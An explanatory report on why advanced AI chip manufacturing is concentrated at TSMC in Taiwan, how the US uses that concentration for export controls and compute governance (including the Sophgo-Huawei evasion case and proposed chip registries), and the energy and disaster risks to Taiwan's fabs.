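# Taiwan's Concentration of Advanced Chip Manufacturing: Lever for Governing AI or Single Point of Failure?

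## What does Taiwan make, and why is so much of it made there?

Taiwan is an island of about 23 million people across a narrow sea from southeastern China. Its factories make most of the world's most advanced computer chips, including nearly all of the processors that train and run large AI models. One company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), owns the plants that matter most for AI. A government that can tell TSMC whom to supply therefore has some say over who builds AI. Policy researchers use the term "compute governance" for governing AI through the chips and data centres it needs. But a war, a blockade or a bad earthquake could stop the supply for everybody. The worry is that Taiwan is what engineers call a single point of failure, a part whose loss stops the whole system because nothing can replace it in time.

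Taiwan's political status is disputed. Its official name is the Republic of China, and an elected government in Taipei runs it with its own armed forces, currency and courts. The People's Republic of China has never governed the island but claims it as Chinese territory, seeks unification and has not ruled out force. The United States cut official ties with Taipei in 1979 to establish them with Beijing. It still sells Taiwan weapons, but it avoids saying whether its forces would defend the island, a policy called "strategic ambiguity". Bloomberg Economics noted in a February 2026 report on the Taiwan Strait that President Trump had kept to that policy in public. Within Taiwan, the governing Democratic Progressive Party has mostly avoided pushing for formal independence, while the opposition Kuomintang favours more engagement with Beijing.

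### From a design to a data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for the huge amount of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. A typical example is Nvidia's B200, a graphics processor (GPU) released in 2024. Nvidia designs the B200 in the United States but has no factory to make it, so it sends the design to TSMC, a foundry (a company that makes chips designed by other companies). Google, Amazon and AMD also use TSMC to make their AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.

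Chips are made in factories called fabs, where machines build up circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. The machines deposit a material, print a pattern on it with light, remove what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat. Each generation of this process is called a node and has a name such as 5nm or 3nm. The number once referred to a length on the chip but is now only a label. The B200 uses a TSMC process in the 5nm family, while AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU use 3nm, according to Epoch AI. TSMC began volume production at 2nm in 2025.

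The leading edge consists of the newest nodes in volume production, but people disagree about where it starts. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2024), the trade body of American chipmakers, follows the US Commerce Department and starts it at 5nm. It uses "advanced" for all logic chips (those that compute rather than store data) under 10nm.

The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. A laser vaporises droplets of molten tin, which give off light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and a series of mirrors projects the pattern onto the wafer. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. Each has about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a joint study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. About 27% of those suppliers are in North America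 and another 27% in Asia. TSMC depends on EUV lithography, which is a chokepoint, a step that so few suppliers can perform that whoever controls it can deny it to others.

TSMC also relies on others for memory. A processor that can do trillions of operations a second wastes that speed if it has to wait for data, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and the memory companies ship it to TSMC for the last difficult step.

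That step is advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's main method for AI chips is CoWoS, short for Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate. The processor dies (rectangles cut from a wafer) and memory stacks are placed side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring. The whole assembly is then mounted on a base that connects it to a circuit board. TSMC makes the interposers and mounts the chips on them itself. It outsources some of the simpler assembly and testing to firms such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*. Epoch AI estimates that the wafer work happens about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and the packaging about eight weeks before. Contract manufacturers, including Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta, then build the packages into servers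 for data centres. The United States had 5,427 data centres in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to an annual survey reported by the Taipei Times (2026).

In 2025, packaging and memory limited the number of AI chips more than the fabs did, and losing the packaging plants alone would have halted AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM that year, but only about 12% of the wafers at 3nm to 5nm. Most of the remaining wafers went into phones, computers and other products. Wafers have since become tight as well. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts AI's share of TSMC's 3nm output at just under 60% in 2026 and expects 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. The Epoch AI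 and SemiAnalysis estimates cover different nodes, so they aren't directly comparable.

### Seventy, sixty-two or ninety per cent?

Published figures for Taiwan's dominance in chipmaking range from 38% to well over 90%. They differ mostly because analysts have divided different quantities by different totals, not because anyone has made a mistake.

| Share | Whose share | Share of what | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
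| 70% | TSMC, in all countries | Foundry revenue, all nodes | 2025 |
| 38% | TSMC, in all countries | Revenue of foundries, packaging firms and makers of their own non-memory chips | 2025 |
| Over 78% | Taiwan's foundries together | Foundry revenue | 2026 |
| 92% | Plants in Taiwan | Capacity for logic under 10nm | 2019 |
| 69% | Plants in Taiwan | Capacity for logic under 10nm | 2022 |
| 62% | Plants in Taiwan | Capacity for cutting-edge logic | 2024 |
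| About 90% | TSMC, in all countries | Fabrication at advanced nodes (3–5nm) | 2025 |
| About 94% | TSMC, in all countries | AI chips of the five largest designers, by number | 2025 |

The 70% figure comes from TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was $122.5 billion, or 69.9% of the world's foundry revenue, while Samsung had 7.2% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.3% (Chang and Huang, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's share reached a record 72.5% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), while Samsung's fell to 5.9% and SMIC's was 5.4% (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026).

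These shares are based on revenue and count everything TSMC sells, from AI processors to display drivers, wherever it is made. They also depend heavily on which companies count as competitors. TrendForce's total for 2025 works out to about $175 billion. Counterpoint Research, another analyst firm, puts the total at $320 billion because it includes packaging companies and firms such as Texas Instruments that manufacture their own chips. Nearly the same TSMC revenue is 70% of the smaller total and 38% of the larger one. In *Taiwan at the Core*, Tung (2026), Taiwan's representative in Singapore, gives the island over 78% of the foundry market, presumably by adding smaller Taiwanese foundries such as UMC to TSMC.

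A different measure, productive capacity by location, shows what an attack on the island would put at risk. The familiar "over 90%" figure originally measured this. BCG and SIA found that in 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for logic chips under 10nm, and South Korea had the other 8%. At the time, this category made up only 2% of the world's capacity for chips of all kinds. It excluded Intel's plants because the company's best process was labeled 10nm, and it still excluded them in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*.

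Later sources repeated the number with less detail. BCG's *Establishing Leadership in Advanced Logic Technology* rounds it to 90% of leading-node capacity. Klingler-Vidra's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, from April 2026, says that TSMC produces more than 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. It gives no year or node for the figure, and it refers to TSMC's output rather than Taiwan's capacity.

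The 92% figure is out of date as a measure of Taiwan's capacity. The two organisations repeated the exercise three years later, and Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, found that Taiwan had 69% of sub-10nm logic capacity in 2022 and South Korea had 31%. They expect Taiwan's share to fall to 47% by 2032 as new plants open abroad. Bloomberg Economics draws partly on their work for its own figure of 62%, based on 2024 capacity. New Samsung lines probably account for some of the drop from 92% to 69% in three years, and a change in counting method could account for some too.

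But comparing capacity overstates Samsung's share of working chips, because capacity counts the wafers a plant can process, whether or not the chips on them work. For much of 2025, only 30% to 40% of Samsung's 3nm chips worked, by TrendForce's estimate, and the company had to buy processors made by TSMC for its Galaxy S25 phones. TSMC's share of working chips must therefore be well above its share of capacity. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC does about 90% of all fabrication at advanced nodes. So the popular claim may be roughly true of TSMC today, though the study it came from measured something else.

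If "most advanced" means the smallest node, TSMC made none of the most advanced chips on sale in spring 2026. Intel and Samsung both had 2nm devices on the market in the first quarter, while TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC's later start has mattered little for AI so far, since the main AI processors of 2025 used nodes from 3nm to 5nm.

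The best current estimate, based on Epoch AI's sales data, is that TSMC made about 94% of the AI chips sold by the five largest designers in 2025. Huawei, one of the five, accounted for roughly 6%. It lost access to TSMC through US export controls (laws that require a licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad) and now uses a separate manufacturing chain. TSMC made nearly all the chips sold by the other four. The estimate counts chips rather than computing power and leaves out smaller designers. Taiwan's own share is somewhat lower because TSMC has begun to make chips in Arizona. Epoch AI describes production as "primarily" in Taiwan but gives no percentage.

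### Why the work gathered in Taiwan

In the early 1970s Taiwan lacked the capital and skills to compete with American and Japanese electronics companies. Klingler-Vidra describes how its officials, among them the economics minister Li Kwoh-ting, chose to specialize in one part of the business, precision manufacturing. In 1973 the government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute, which licensed a production process from RCA, an American electronics firm, and trained a generation of engineers on it. Public subsidies followed, including tax credits for up to 35% of a plant's capital costs.

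The decisive idea was a business model in which a company makes chips only for other firms and sells none of its own. Morris Chang, who had spent decades at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC on that model in 1987. A chip designer who hands over a blueprint has to trust the manufacturer not to copy it or favour a competing product, and TSMC had no competing product. Samsung has never been able to offer quite the same assurance because it sells its own phones and processors. The model also removed the largest barrier to starting a chip company, the cost of building a factory, so Nvidia could grow without ever paying for one.

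A chipmaker saves a great deal by spreading its fixed costs over many customers. BCG and SIA estimated in 2021 that an advanced logic fab costs $30–40 billion to build and run over ten years. Much of that cost is the same whether the plant is full or half empty, so the owner needs many orders, preferably from industries that do not all slump at once. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, and when phone sales weakened in 2026, it used the free 3nm lines for AI chips. Research costs can also be spread over more sales. TSMC spent 6.5% of its revenue, about $8 billion, on research and development in 2025. Samsung's foundry business has a tenth of TSMC's sales and would have to spend more than 60% of them to match that sum, unless the rest of Samsung paid for it.

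Size also improves the product, through yield: the fraction of the dies on a wafer that work. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that TSMC and a rival both spend $18,000 to process a wafer with room for 60 large dies. The cost of each good chip is

cost per good chip = cost of the wafer ÷ (number of dies × yield).

If TSMC's yield is 80%, it gets 48 good chips, which cost $375 each to make. If the rival's yield is 40%, it gets 24, which cost $750 each. At a selling price of $600, TSMC makes $10,800 on the wafer and the rival loses $3,600, although both ran the same number of wafers through equally expensive machines.

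A foundry's yield, the share of its chips that work, rises with practice. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, any of which can introduce a defect, and engineers find the step responsible by examining failed chips, changing something and running more wafers. The foundry with the most orders gets the most data from this process, so it improves sooner, which brings it the next round of orders.

Defect rates matter more for AI chips because the chips are so big. If defects fall at random on the wafer, a standard approximation gives the yield as e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. With one defect per ten square centimetres, a phone chip of one square centimetre has a yield of 90%, while a die of eight square centimetres, about the size of Nvidia's H100, has a yield of 45%. Halving the defects raises the phone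 chip's yield by five percentage points, to 95%, and the AI chip's by 22, to 67%. Designers reduce the effect by building in spare circuits, so that a die with a small flaw can still be sold. A second-best foundry can therefore make small chips profitably and still be a poor choice for a large AI processor.

Phone chips are usually the first to be made on a new node, which also helps. TSMC's 4nm process was in its fourth year of volume production in 2025, when Nvidia was using a version of it for Blackwell, the chip family that includes the B200. By then, makers of small chips had already paid for much of what TSMC needed to learn about the process.

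Little of the benefit has reached customers through lower prices. TSMC's average price per wafer rose about 16% a year from 2019 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, partly because newer nodes cost more to run and partly because no other supplier could match its volume and yield.

These factors help explain TSMC's success, but not why its plants are in Taiwan, since it could in principle have achieved the same economies of scale elsewhere. Subsidies are one explanation. BCG and SIA estimate that a new fab costs 25% to 50% more over ten years in the United States than in Asia, and they attribute 40% to 70% of the gap to government incentives. That estimate deserves some caution because SIA's members stood to gain from American subsidies, which Congress approved in 2022. Even if it were exact, subsidies alone would not explain why the plants are in Taiwan rather than elsewhere in Asia. The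 same study estimates that South Korea and Singapore offered about as much support as Taiwan, and that mainland China offered more.

The better explanation is that skilled workers and suppliers are clustered in Taiwan. By the early 1990s the Hsinchu Science Park, south of Taipei, held more than 140 chip firms and some 30,000 workers, and it drew Taiwanese engineers home from the United States. Suppliers moved in to be near their largest customer. ASML opened a centre in Taiwan to train people on its EUV machines, and Entegris, an American materials company, put $500 million into a plant in Kaohsiung to supply chemicals for advanced nodes. If a fab develops a fault at night, the right specialist can be there by morning. Much of what these people know is hard to write down, so when TSMC started up in Arizona, it had to fly in thousands of workers from Taiwan to help train the local staff.

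## How does reliance on one chipmaker give governments a lever over AI?

A government that wants to influence who builds powerful AI could try to control the data, the algorithms or the chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips are the best target. Their argument, which is the standard case for compute governance, rests on four properties of AI chips.

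Large collections of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a big power supply. An owner could still put a data centre underground or inside another factory, and an inspector who finds the building may still not know what its computers are doing.

Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can stop others from using them. A chip can do only so much work in an hour, so capacity that one company uses is unavailable to the rest. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free once they are public. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Chips are also quantifiable. An inspector can count them and look up how many operations each performs per second, whereas nobody has a good measure of the talent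 in a laboratory.

The fourth property, concentrated supply, makes the other three much more useful. A regulator who had to watch hundreds of chipmakers would miss some, but for AI chips the regulator needs the cooperation of only TSMC and a few others. A customer TSMC turns away has no comparable supplier. Sastry and colleagues think governments could use this concentration to see who is building large AI systems, to steer computing power towards some projects and away from others, and to enforce rules against reckless development.

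Some dangerous models, such as specialised military ones, may need too little computing power for chip controls to stop them. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer chips each year, so that level becomes harder to govern through chips. But the most capable systems have kept needing more computing power. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years. Chip controls therefore mainly affect the companies building the most capable systems, and give governments some time before others can build similar systems at low cost.

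The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the general pattern in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), an article mainly about banking and the internet. Global networks tend to grow hubs because each newcomer benefits from connecting where everyone else already has. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off and watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint and panopticon effects. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

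TSMC is a hub of this kind. But under the theory, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and officials able to use it. TSMC's main plants are in Taiwan, yet the US government has used them as a lever more than any other government has.

### How American law applies in a Taiwanese factory

American export law covers American goods and, under the foreign direct product rule, some foreign goods made with American technology. Suppose TSMC makes a processor in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, using an etching machine from Lam Research, a Californian company, to cut a pattern into the wafer. Lam built that machine with technology that American export law controls, so the machine is a "direct product" of the technology. If such a machine is a major component of the plant, the plant's chips can fall under American law too, even if the designer, manufacturer and buyer are all outside the United States.

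TSMC needs a licence to ship some of the chips that fall under the law, depending on the chip and the buyer. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, has required a licence to send China any chip above a set performance. Under the 2023 version of the rules, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 scores 4,992 and the H100 about 15,800. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that need licences for goods others can buy freely. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has been on it since 2019. In 2020 BIS extended the direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, and that September TSMC stopped supplying the company, which had been one of its largest customers.

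TSMC could escape the rule only by removing American technology from its plants. No foundry has done this at the leading edge, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states that advanced chips cannot be produced without American technology, software and tools. TSMC also needs American firms to service its machines, and its biggest customers are American. The US government can direct TSMC because American companies dominate several kinds of chipmaking tool, and this gives it a lever over AI because TSMC dominates the manufacture of AI chips.

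### The Sophgo case

The most serious known failure of the lever began in 2023, three years into TSMC's ban on supplying Huawei. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered 7nm dies from TSMC as if they were its own product. According to TechSpot, which cites Reuters, Huawei had given its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. TSMC made the dies, and they ended up in Huawei's main AI processors, the Ascend 910B and 910C.

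TSMC made nearly three million of the dies, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei AI processor*, another summary of Reuters's reporting. The House Select Committee on China (2026), citing SemiAnalysis, values the wafers at roughly $500 million. That comes to about $170 a die. Each 910C contains two dies, so the orders would have been enough for almost 1.5 million of these processors.

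The deception was easier because TSMC had sold bare dies, which someone else then joined to memory. In 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any order with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A customer could stay under that number, take only the die and have another company package it into something much more powerful. BIS also found that contracts could forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's confidential design files, and that a chip's speed is hard to work out even with those files, so in practice the foundry relied on what the customer declared.

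In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to analyze them, opened a Huawei 910B and found a TSMC die that neither TSMC nor the US government had detected, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the Commerce Department. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In November the department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers AI chips made at 7nm or below. In January 2025 it put Sophgo and 15 other companies on the Entity List and issued new rules for foundries.

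TSMC itself may be fined. American law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, or $1 billion on sales of $500 million, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that a penalty of that size or more was possible. A fine that large would be unusually harsh. Seagate, an American hard drive maker, paid $300 million in 2023 for sending Huawei over $1.1 billion worth of drives, or about 27% of their value. In August 2026 the House committee still described the TSMC fine as potential.

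The case weakens the claim that a single chipmaker is easy to supervise. Huawei was the most closely watched customer in the industry and TSMC had strong reasons not to supply it, yet millions of TSMC dies reached it over about two years. The House committee argued in *Chinese Chip Production Lags Far Behind U.S. Thanks To American Export Controls* (2025) that Huawei's flagship chip was really made in Taiwan and South Korea. If so, some of the AI chips Huawei sold in 2025 contained dies that TSMC made before the cut-off.

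But Huawei took this risk because it had no good alternative. It already had the design and lacked only a factory that could make the chip in volume. Once TSMC knew who the real buyer was, it could end the supply at once by stopping the orders, which would not have been possible with a leaked algorithm.

### What a foundry has to check

BIS wrote its January 2025 rule, usually called the foundry due diligence rule, to close the gap that Sophgo had used. A foundry must presume that any logic chip made at 16/14nm or below is a restricted AI processor and needs a licence for any destination. It can ship the chip without a licence only after showing otherwise.

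It can do this by relying on a designer whom BIS trusts. The rule listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Taiwan's MediaTek. A designer outside the list could count as "authorized" if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or a country friendly to the United States, had no Chinese parent, and agreed to let the foundry report on it. Authorized designers were supposed to apply for full approval by April 2026, but BIS (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December.

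For other designers, the foundry could ship a chip if the foundry itself or one of 24 approved packaging companies packaged it and confirmed that the finished product had fewer than about 30 billion transistors. A recent iPhone processor has around 20 billion and an H100 has 80 billion, so this limit separates most phone chips from most AI chips. BIS chose these criteria because someone other than the customer can verify them. A foundry knows which node it used, and whoever packages the chip can count its dies.

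The rule also lets Washington monitor TSMC's orders, an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. Every quarter, a foundry must tell BIS which restricted chips it sold to each authorized designer, with product names and quantities. It must also fill in a vetting form with questions such as whether the final destination is a freight company or whether a buyer seems to be paying too much. BIS gave foundries this duty because they are few compared with the designers and packagers they deal with.

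*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies by a former TSMC lawyer and a trade researcher, judged that the foundry rule closed most of the old loopholes. It also warned that the rule would affect more than AI chips. A Chinese company designing an ordinary 16nm chip could never become approved or authorized, so it would have to find an approved packager outside China or lose its supply.

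The rule's legal basis soon became doubtful. Its worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in a companion regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. Foundries could now argue that the presumption no longer triggered a licence requirement. The House committee believed that TSMC had kept following the rule, but urged BIS to say that it still applied. In July, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter describing the loophole as open. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, had warned in June that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms might order custom chips from TSMC, according to the Miami Herald.

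On 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the direct product rule for AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's law firm summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The new rule also narrows the ways a foundry can clear a chip from a designer who is neither approved nor authorized. Three days later, Morales (2026) wrote in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that TSMC had reportedly stopped deliveries while those customers proved that their chips complied. The chips at risk included ones for phones, televisions and cars.

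For eighteen months, the check on Chinese front companies depended partly on TSMC's willingness to follow a rule that might not have been enforceable. TSMC's market share did not fall in that time, so Washington still had the hub it needed. The weakness was that Washington had not kept its own regulations in order.

The US government also uses the lever to permit sales. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. BIS had previously reviewed such sales with a presumption of denial. One condition is that production for China must not take foundry capacity away from production for American customers. Sastry and colleagues saw "allocation" as a way to favour safe and beneficial uses of AI, but here the US government used it to put American buyers first.

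### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan has its own export control law, and TSMC's plants are on its territory. In June 2025 its trade authority added Huawei and SMIC to a list of entities that Taiwanese firms need a permit to supply with strategic high-tech goods. This changed little for AI processors, since American rules already kept TSMC from making them for either company. It mattered more for the smaller Taiwanese suppliers of materials, equipment and construction services that Chinese fabs can use.

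Taiwan acted alone only once that year, and soon backed down. South Africa had been pressing it to move its representative office out of Pretoria, the seat of government. On 23 September, Taiwan announced that exports of 47 chip-related products to South Africa would need prior approval. South Africa's foreign ministry pointed out that the country supplies platinum-group metals the chip industry needs, and asked for talks. Taiwan suspended the measure after two days.

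The dispute with South Africa is weak evidence, because it was a single brief case and was not about AI. South Africa also buys few chips directly, since most of the chips it uses arrive inside imported products. A threat to a country that builds large data centres would be far more serious, but the countries that do so are mostly the United States and its partners. Taiwan depends on them for weapons and support, so it has little freedom to use its chips against them. In practice, Taiwan can more easily strengthen American export controls, or quietly enforce them poorly, than run a policy of its own.

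### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Critics object that a control at the factory does not affect chips that have already left it. TSMC knows how many processors it has made for Nvidia, but not who will own them a year later. A company in Singapore or Malaysia can buy servers legally and send them on to China. In November 2026 American lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into possible transfers of this kind, involving the Singapore firm Megaspeed and Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A Chinese developer can also rent chips located abroad over the internet.

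No one knows how many chips are diverted. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that most assessments considered diversion relatively small, but it was written in September 2024, a month before TechInsights opened the Huawei processor. Estimates of smuggling are based on what investigators have noticed, and at that point they had missed nearly three million dies.

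Rented chips are easier to govern than smuggled ones, because the data centre's owner keeps them and can disconnect a tenant. Until recently, American rules mostly did not restrict such rentals. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply AI chips, anywhere in the world, to a data centre that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. BIS set the threshold at a combined score of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer across several sites. Operators already serving Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

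These measures support the critics' main point, because a control at the foundry has to be followed by controls on distributors and then on cloud companies, each a larger group that is harder to watch. CSIS expected export controls to be evaded and called them "speed bumps," meant to slow China for a while so that the United States can extend its lead.

Even so, the foundry control limits smugglers to diverting chips that TSMC has made for other buyers. They have to move these physically, a few servers at a time, often without the manufacturer's support. Ordering directly from the foundry, as Sophgo did, is a much greater threat to the policy, because a front company can then get its own design made in whatever quantity it can pay for.

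A deeper objection is that developers may stop needing large clusters in one place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey by a computer scientist at the University of Chester, notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. If that method keeps up with the frontier, regulators will find it much harder to detect a training run. Developers would still need chips, though, and most of those would still come from TSMC, so the foundry's records would become more valuable as detection in data centres became less reliable.

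### Treaties and chip registries

Today's controls serve one country's policy towards another, but some researchers want to use the same chokepoint for international agreements on AI safety. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for nuclear weapons. Only countries that accepted safety rules for the largest AI systems, and let an international agency check compliance, could import state-of-the-art AI chips. He thinks chips suit this kind of agreement better than nuclear materials do, because many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three manufacturers, while the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls have between 6 and 59 each.

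Under such proposals, TSMC would have three new jobs, the simplest of which is registering chips. Each AI chip would get a unique identifier at the factory, and a registry would record its owners until it was destroyed. Random audits would check that chips were at their recorded locations. Ansari rates registries as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips below 14nm in 2023.

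A registry would miss any chips the factory didn't report, so inspectors would also have to check the factory's own count. This is difficult because some dies on a wafer don't work. If a wafer has room for 60 large dies and 48 of them work, a dishonest plant could report only 36 and keep a quarter of its good chips out of the registry. To catch this, inspectors would need the plant's defect data or custody of its scrap. Foundries closely guard their yield figures, which show the share of dies that work, because customers and rivals could learn a great deal from them.

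The most demanding task would be to build the controls into the chips themselves. One design that Ansari reviews puts up to 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each of which stops part of the processor unless it receives a fresh digital licence. At 40,000 transistors a block, this would take up 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. The key for checking licences would be part of the circuit pattern, so the foundry would build it into every chip and could refuse to manufacture designs without these controls. No working prototype exists. Governments that import the chips would also have to accept that somebody abroad could switch the chips off. Sastry and colleagues, who discuss similar ideas, call them highly speculative and warn about the concentration of power.

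The problem Ansari stresses most is time. He cites an estimate that on-chip controls need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely, which from 2026 means some time between late 2031 and 2034. The controls depend on a handful of companies still making the world's advanced chips by then, and Ansari says a system designed around concentrated manufacturing is "building on a foundation it cannot control". China is spending heavily to end its dependence on those companies, and Ansari notes, citing a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, that controls that are too strict may speed up this effort. (Such controls may also weaken deterrence, since China has less to lose from a halt in supply if it already cannot buy the chips.)

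The argument is sound as a warning, but the erosion is uneven. Outside China, dependence on TSMC has increased, as its record market share in 2026 suggests. Ansari describes concentration by company rather than by location, so a new TSMC plant in Arizona does not in itself reduce it. Inside China, dependence on TSMC has already partly ended, because Chinese fabs now make Huawei's processors. A registry at TSMC could cover almost every AI developer except the Chinese ones. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would also need inspectors at SMIC, and only the Chinese government could let them in.

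## What could stop Taiwan's fabs, and how likely is it?

A licence, a chip registry or a treaty that works through TSMC is useful only while TSMC's fabs are running. A modern fab runs day and night and cannot easily pause. Each wafer takes two to three months to process, and many steps need a vacuum or a closely controlled temperature. A voltage dip lasting a fraction of a second can ruin the wafers inside the machines.

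### What a fab needs every day

TSMC uses about 9% of Taiwan's electricity, and its share should reach 15% around 2030, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*. Fabs also rinse wafers with extremely pure water, which TSMC gets from reservoirs and its own recycling plants in Taiwan.

Most other supplies come from abroad. Helium cools the wafers and helps engineers find leaks in vacuum equipment. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern, comes largely from Japan and spoils within months, so a plant can't stockpile it. The machines need spare parts from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and visits from their manufacturers' engineers. Customers send their designs through undersea data cables. High-bandwidth memory arrives from South Korea by air, and finished AI chips usually leave by air too.

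If all traffic to the island stopped, these goods would run short over weeks or months. The exact order in which they would run out is uncertain, because chipmakers seldom publish how much they keep in stock. Electricity would probably run short before most of them, because Taiwan generates nearly half of it from natural gas and can store less than two weeks' supply of the gas.

| Fuel | Share of Taiwan's electricity, 2025 | Reserve at normal use |
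|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 48% | 11–12 days |
| Coal | 35% | 40 days |
| Crude oil | Very little | 140 days |
| Renewables | 13% | None needed |

Taiwan imports around 96% of its energy, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026). Its imported gas arrives by tanker as liquefied natural gas (LNG), at about −162°C. Only specialised terminals can unload it and turn it back into gas, and until then it has to stay in insulated tanks, where a little boils off every day. In April, an energy official told the Taipei Times (2026) that Taiwan had about 11 days of LNG in reserve and that this would rise to 14 days in 2027. Japan's main utilities held about 20 days' worth in March, according to Argus Media.

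Adding storage is slow. New LNG infrastructure can take six to eight years, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Energy Security Returns to the Forefront* (2026), and one terminal fell behind schedule partly because its builders moved it 1.2 kilometres further offshore to protect algal reefs.

A 12-day gas reserve is calculated at normal consumption. If the government rationed power immediately and halved gas use, the same reserve would last 24 days. According to CSIS, a public think tank in Taipei estimates that the island could last more than 40 days without imports by using all its stockpiles and renewables.

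Without gas, Taiwan would still have about half its usual electricity, which is several times what TSMC needs. The government could keep the fabs running for a while by cutting power to other users. But TSMC relies on some of those users, including its suppliers and the waterworks, and electronics manufacturing as a whole uses nearly a quarter of the supply, according to the Atlantic Council. Coal plants would also have to run harder to replace the gas, so the coal would last less than 40 days. Once both fuels ran out, Taiwan would have only the sources that supplied about a sixth of its electricity in 2025.

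### Earthquakes, drought and bad chemicals

Local accidents and natural disasters interrupt the fabs fairly often, and TSMC has so far recovered fast. In April 2024 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, struck near Hualien on the east coast. TSMC had more than 70% of its machines working again within ten hours and put its loss at about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million) after insurance. A weaker earthquake in January 2025 struck closer to the fabs in Tainan and cost more, about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million). That was about half a day's revenue for TSMC, which averaged $336 million a day in 2025.

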